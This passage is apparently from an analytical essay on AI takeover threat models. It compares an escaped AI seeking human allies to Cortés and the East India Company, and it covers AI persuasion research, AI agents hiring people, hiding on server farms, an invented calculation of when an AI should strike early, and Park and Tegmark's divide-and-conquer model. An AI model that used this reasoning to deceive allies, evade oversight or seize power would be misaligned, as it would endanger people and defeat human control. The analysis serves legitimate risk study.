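Patel was more sceptical about Shulman's bargain. He hoped that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, though he could imagine an AI getting a server farm by posing as a human group. Shulman replied that an AI could argue that it had never consented to human rule, and that treating its hosts well afterwards would take few of its resources. Patel then gave an example that supports Shulman's case better than either argument. Lyndon Johnson persuaded southern conservatives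 for decades that he was on their side, then did the opposite of what they expected as president. But Johnson's backers had no reason to think him unusually dangerous, whereas a government would know it was dealing with an escaped AI unless the AI hid what it was.

The most isolated governments might have the least to lose by accepting, but they also have the fewest factories and data centres to offer.

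### How persuasive AI systems are

Shulman expected a superhuman negotiator to do better than the best human politicians, but he also said that people resist persuasion and that propaganda is not a "magic weapon". More recently, researchers at Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and two other universities ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

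In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AIs moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Of those who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

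The AIs seem to have won by writing more, and faster, than the debaters. They sent about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. So the study is weak evidence that AIs have what Kokotajlo called cunning.

The AIs' effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and their effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. An ally has to stay loyal for much longer than a conversation lasts, though an AI could keep talking to it. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that they paid people to sit through the conversations, and that an AI may not be able to reach the people it wants to persuade. A minister deciding whether to give an AI a data centre would have advisers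 and far more than £1 at stake.

People were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones did. This would help an AI that meant to break its promises.

### Hiring people

An AI could also pay people, as the Company paid its sepoys. Shulman pointed out that North Korea already steals money online and thought an AI could use stolen funds to hire people for small jobs. He did not think even tens of billions of dollars would buy a national army.

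Since early 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) have had a website for hiring people, called RentAHuman. Agents can search profiles, assign a job and pay in cryptocurrency. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes the site as probably a gimmick and reports that early offers included $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* (2026) reports that some jobs drew many applicants but nobody completed them, and that humans often seemed to be setting the tasks.

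The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni* (2026) relays a report by the magazine Futurism about an AI agent that hired a man in Mexico to release a captured lobster into the sea. The agent chose him from dozens of applicants. Its human operators said it made most of the decisions, but they supervised it throughout and had to describe photos and videos to it. The man worked for two days. The system recorded a payment, but he said he never received it.

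*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé 2026) still called RentAHuman's success symbolic in October 2026. The company's own page, *Hire humans for any task*, claims more than 787,000 profiles. If that is roughly true, many people are willing to take a small job from an AI, and the site lacks AI employers. But holding up a sign is very different from fighting for an employer, which sepoys did for decades partly because they trusted the East India Company to pay them.

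### Hardware, reinforcements and training

Cortés and Pizarro both received reinforcements by sea, but an AI has no homeland to send help. It runs on machines that people power and repair, and can switch off.

Shulman accepted that this is a real weakness. Large server farms are easy to identify, so he thought AIs would be most vulnerable at the start and would probably try to stay hidden. Copying an AI is easy because storage is cheap, but running the copy may be hard. In his example, a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, take up 80 terabytes. The leading chips then had 80 to 160 gigabytes of fast memory each, so one copy would need 500 to 1,000 of them. A smaller version could run on fewer chips but would lose some of the original's abilities.

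This dependence gives a human ally some leverage, much as the Spaniards' need for a refuge let Tlaxcala raise its demands in 1520. It also gives the AI a strong reason to look for an ally that owns data centres. An AI that stayed hidden might not need a homeland, because companies would keep building computers that could run more copies of it.

An AI would also begin inside the society it wanted to control. It would already know the languages and much of the politics, so it would be more like the East India Company's men in Bengal than like Cortés.

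But people can train an AI, which no ruler could do to a conquistador. Developers can put an AI in thousands of staged situations to see whether it misbehaves, and reward it for revealing evidence of a plot. Shulman thought that no human conspiracy had ever faced this problem, and called the AIs' position "astonishingly difficult". This is one reason he gave for putting the chance of a forcible takeover at only one in four or one in five. His estimate assumes that people keep control of the training, but his scenario begins with them losing it.

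### Why an AI might act early

Shulman gave two reasons why some AIs might not wait until they no longer needed anyone's help, even if AIs are weakest at the start. People might discover them while they waited, and newer AIs with different goals might replace them.

Cortés had a similar problem because he had Spanish rivals. If he had waited in Cuba until he had enough men to fight without Tlaxcala's help, somebody else would probably have conquered Mexico.

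Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of winning if it acts now and a 60 percent chance if it waits two years, but each year there is a 50 percent chance that a rival replaces it. Waiting gives it a 15 percent chance overall (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6), so it should wait. But if a human ally could raise its chance of winning now to 20 percent, it should act at once. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how an offer of human help could lead an AI to attempt a takeover when it would otherwise have waited.

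An AI that acts early is also more likely to fail, which would give people a warning. That warning may not be enough, since the Mexica and the Maya of Yucatán both drove the Spaniards out but later lost to them. People could respond to a failed takeover much faster than the Mexica could, for example by shutting down similar systems, but they would have to agree to do it.

### A model of divide and conquer

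Park and Tegmark's *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) mathematically models when people would unite against a common threat. The two sides are a "pro-human movement", which wants to limit AI to uses that help workers instead of replacing them, and an "AI replacement movement" of people and companies that oppose such limits. Neither side is an AI, but the same mathematics could describe people resisting an AI and its allies.

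The pro-human side divides its strength equally among m parts. The other side is s times as strong in total and has n parts. They fight one battle at a time, and each side's chance of winning depends on the strength of the part it sends. The pro-human side wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + x), where x = sm/n. It loses the war once it has lost m more battles than it has won, and wins the war once it has won n more than it has lost. Unless x is exactly 1, its chance of winning the war is

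q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n)).

The table applies this formula to an opponent with ten parts.

| Opponent's total strength | Pro-human side united | Two parts | Three parts | Five parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 90% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Twice as strong | 80% | 84% | 79% | 33% |
| Four times as strong | 60% | 39% | 8% | 0.1% |

A united movement is more likely to win each battle, but it loses the war if it loses its first battle. A little division therefore helps against a weak opponent. Park and Tegmark prove that unity is always best against a strong enough opponent.

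The opponent's unity matters just as much. If the side that was four times as strong fought as one, a united pro-human side would win only 20 percent of the time, and a pro-human side split in two would win only 12 percent. That makes it important whether AIs would cooperate better than the conquistadors, who often fought each other. Copies of one AI might well do so. Shulman pointed out that training constantly creates and discards copies, so an AI might not care much whether a particular copy survives. But the argument that AIs would act early assumes that they are rivals, so it is weaker if they cooperate easily.

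Park and Tegmark then ask whether a group would agree to unite. Uniting costs each member c now and brings it b in every later period if the movement wins. Members discount the future at a rate r, and any of them can veto the plan. If uniting would raise the chance of winning from q₀ to q₁, a member refuses when

(b/c) × (q₁ − q₀) / (e^r − 1) < 1.

In the bottom row of the table, merging two parts into one raises the chance from 39 to 60 percent. In that case, a patient member (r = 0.1) agrees if b is more than about half of c, while a short-sighted one (r = 1) agrees only if b is more than eight times c.

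Park and Tegmark name five weaknesses that keep people from uniting. People may be short-sighted, underestimate how much defeat would hurt them, or think they would gain from the other side's victory. They may also see no point in making sacrifices for unity, because they believe either that defeat is certain or that victory is.

The lords of Tlaxcala had the third weakness, which Park and Tegmark call collaborationism, but collaborating wasn't clearly a mistake for them, since their families were doing well in 1550. Warning people about a shared danger won't unite them if some of them really would gain from collaborating, at least for a generation.

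In the model, no one changes sides. A side that wins a battle gains ground but no soldiers, so neither side's strength changes during the war. But Texcoco went over to Cortés with its army. The model therefore probably understates how dangerous division is when an invader can recruit. Park and Tegmark's military examples also leave out changes of side. In one, Napoleon beat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrian troops in Italy in 1796–97 with 38,000 of his own by fighting them separately.

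Their most hopeful example is the Writers Guild of America, which won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after a 146-day strike. The guild had leverage because film studios still needed writers, and one member said during the strike that the unions would lose that leverage within three years.

### Whether people would unite this time

People today can talk to one another across the world and read about what happened to Tlaxcala, advantages that the peoples of Mexico lacked in 1519. But the rulers of India could also talk to one another and knew a good deal about the Company, and their alliances against it still failed. An AI that had hacked people's communication networks could read their plans, as the Company did through its newswriters.

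The presidents of the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that this might help if AI agents broke into one country's systems and the other had to show that it had not ordered an attack. OpenAI's agents had already hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. But an investor quoted in the article said the real questions were what counted as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

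The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not launch major operations by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the more general Chinese account, Xi Jinping said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

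That same week the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips Chinese firms rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China had threatened countermeasures and that the summit brought no major breakthrough.

If both countries keep the promise about military decisions, Shulman's first scenario, in which automated armies stop taking orders, would become less likely. The promise does not cover his second, in which an escaped AI offers a government a deal. The chip limits may even make such a deal more attractive to China, since they are meant to keep it behind, though China has as much reason as anyone to fear an AI it can't control. North Korea, Shulman's first example of a country that might accept, is not part of these talks.

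### When the AI no longer needs allies

Shulman also argued that an AI with better weapons would need fewer allies. He said that in the two wars between the United States and Iraq, American forces destroyed perhaps a hundred times as much as they lost, largely because their weapons were more accurate. An AI could quickly improve a small country's targeting and military intelligence, before it had built anything new.

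Patel objected that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten the United States with old weapons. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in those wars, but that legal and moral limits kept them from suppressing an insurgency. He thought an AI would be strong at suppressing insurgencies because it could listen and watch through billions of phones. But his argument applies only after the AI has won control of a territory, so it bears more on whether people could rebel later than on how an AI would win control.

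Patel then said that conquerors usually spare the people they conquer because people are most of what makes a territory valuable. Shulman replied that an AI might not have this reason. If it had machines that could rebuild an industrial economy by themselves, it could survive a war that killed nearly everyone. He called the need for such machines an extreme technological demand, because today's chips depend on huge supply chains.

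Until then, an AI would have to keep some people working for it, and those people could bargain, as Tlaxcala's nobles did for a generation. But Shulman's AI asks its allies to build server farms and robots, so a government that kept its side of the deal would weaken its own bargaining position.
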